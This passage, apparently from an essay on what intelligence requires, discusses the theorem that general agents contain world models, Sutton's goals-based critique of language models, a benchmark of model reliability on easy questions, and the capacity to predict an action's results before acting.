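The theorem shows that anyone who knows what the agent would do for each goal can calculate a model of the environment. "World model" is an ambiguous term, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, and can refer to anything from a video generator to a learned simulator. Here it means an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Its error is limited by

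$$\big|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the true probability is 0.7 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.22 of the truth when $n$ is 11 and within 0.07 when $n$ is 101. Even an agent that succeeded only a tenth as often as the best possible agent would give the same accuracy if it kept up that rate on goals about nine times as long.

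#### How the proof works

The proof uses the agent's choices between two bets. Suppose pressing a button on a faulty coffee machine produces a cup 70% of the time. An agent has to press it ten times, and it succeeds either by getting at most $r$ cups or by getting more than $r$. Richens and colleagues show that its actions reveal which goal it is pursuing.

When $r$ is small, "more than $r$" is the better bet. It succeeds 65% of the time at $r=6$ but only 38% at $r=7$, so the best agent switches to "at most 7". An observer who sees the switch at 7 can infer that the machine works between 64% and 73% of the time. With a hundred presses, the agent would switch at 70, which narrows the range to 69.3% to 70.3%. Repeating this for every action in every state gives the whole model. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

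Richens and colleagues also tried the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent broke the third assumption because it failed completely at some goals, but the researchers still recovered a model with a low average error. The error fell as the agent learned to achieve longer goals.

#### What the theorem leaves out

Short-sighted agents don't need a model of the world. Richens and colleagues prove that if every goal depends only on what happens immediately after one action, even a perfect agent's choices reveal nothing about the probabilities of each action's outcomes. For example, to get coffee, such an agent has to know which button is most likely to produce it, but not how likely. Agents with longer-term goals can also lack knowledge of very rare events.

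The theorem doesn't apply directly to an agent in the real world, because the agent never sees all of that world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially visible environments and to less general agents.

The theorem also does not show how an agent uses its model, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. This matters for Block's argument because a table listing the best action for every history and goal would satisfy all three assumptions. An observer could recover a model from the table, and the programmers would have needed that model to fill it in, but an agent using the table would only look up actions. The theorem therefore shows that this kind of competence requires information about the environment, but not that an agent must plan with it.

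Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. That is right if it means that an agent needs this information to be competent. But a model-free training rule could still produce such an agent, since Bush and colleagues' Sokoban network learned about the effects of pushes under a rule of that kind. The theorem doesn't cover their network or Lind's learner, because nobody can give them new goals.

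### Goals and consequences

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made a different case against language models in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and said that predicting the next word isn't a goal because it changes nothing in the world. In his view, a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen, so it never detects a difference between what it predicted and what happened in the world. Animals keep learning from the consequences of their actions throughout their lives.

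Lind's learner meets this standard better than a language model trained only on text. It has a goal, because food has an inborn value for it, and it learns from every outcome. Few people would call it the more intelligent of the two, so goals and learning from consequences can't be sufficient for intelligence, though they might still be necessary.

Sutton's description fits the first stage of a language model's training much better than the later stages. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from whether its answers were right, which is a consequence of what it wrote. Sutton regards mathematics as a special case, because working out what follows from assumptions doesn't require learning how the physical world behaves. But agents also act in environments where they can be surprised. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten the game *Pokémon FireRed*, and in ARC-AGI-3 a model can discover the goal only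 by seeing what its actions do.

The objection still applies to how long the learning lasts. An agent's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so what it learns is in its activations, its notes and the record of the session. Wang and colleagues' network adapted to wins and losses with its weights frozen, which shows that this can be real learning. But a rat that has learned a maze still knows it the next day, whereas an agent has to start again unless its notes are saved.

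#### Whose goals they are

A language model might also lack goals of its own, since people choose its tasks and its training rewards. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon argue in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) that reinforcement learning usually treats reward as supplied from outside, while much of what animals do, such as playing, seems to come from drives that are hard to express as external rewards.

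On one account, a goal is a preference between kinds of experience, and it determines which differences an agent needs to represent. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat every route as the same. If they also want coffee, they have to separate the routes that pass a café from the rest. If that is right, researchers could test for goals in a language model by changing its task, keeping its surroundings the same, and checking whether its activations begin to separate situations it previously treated alike.

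If an agent passed, it would have a goal in the sense that planning requires, even though someone else had chosen it. The origin of a goal doesn't seem relevant to intelligence. An accountant needs as much intelligence to work out a client's taxes as to work out her own, and rats didn't choose to be hungry. The origin makes more difference to what a system does when nobody has given it a task, since a rat will look for food but most language models do nothing until someone prompts them.

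### Reliability

Models that solve hard problems still make mistakes on easy ones. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer consistently across repeated tries and variants.

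Random mistakes would produce part of this drop, since a model that makes them on 3% of questions will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The researchers also built each group from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong, so the results don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Most of the errors are therefore weak evidence about planning or deliberation.

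These results bear on the performance criteria. Legg and Hutter's measure uses average success, so the relevant figure is the success rate on a single try. Consistency matters more for Chollet's measure, because a model that solves one question and fails a close variant has learned a narrower skill than it seemed to have. It also matters for the theorem about general agents, which requires a minimum rate of success on every goal in a set. The results don't help answer Block's question about how a system produces its behaviour, because people also miscount mugs and a complete lookup table would never make a mistake.

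### Which capacities intelligence requires

None of these definitions names all four capacities the baker used when she ran out of eggs. Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't require any particular internal process, though an agent that looks ahead will do better in their slide example. Chollet's definition doesn't require one either, but a system that can recombine what it knows has an advantage on unfamiliar tasks, so systematicity matters here.

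The best candidate for a minimum requirement is the ability to represent an action before taking it and predict its results, including in new situations. This ability separates Popperian creatures from Skinnerian ones. The requirement also excludes a lookup table, which produces good actions without representing alternatives. It is a modest requirement, since a rat that stops pressing a lever because it no longer wants the sugar it delivers may meet it in a simple form.

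Multi-step plans and long deliberation extend this ability, but they don't seem necessary for any intelligence. An animal that could predict only the next outcome would be less intelligent than one that could work out a route, but it would still be choosing for a reason. Experience can also reduce the need to deliberate. Jensen and colleagues' network, for example, used fewer imagined moves as it improved.

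A system's need to represent other agents' goals depends most on its environment. A solitary animal could be good at finding food and avoiding obstacles without representing what any other animal wants. It would do badly in a group, where the outcome of an action often depends on what others are trying to do. Similarly, a language model working with people can't predict what its advice will lead to without some idea of what they want.
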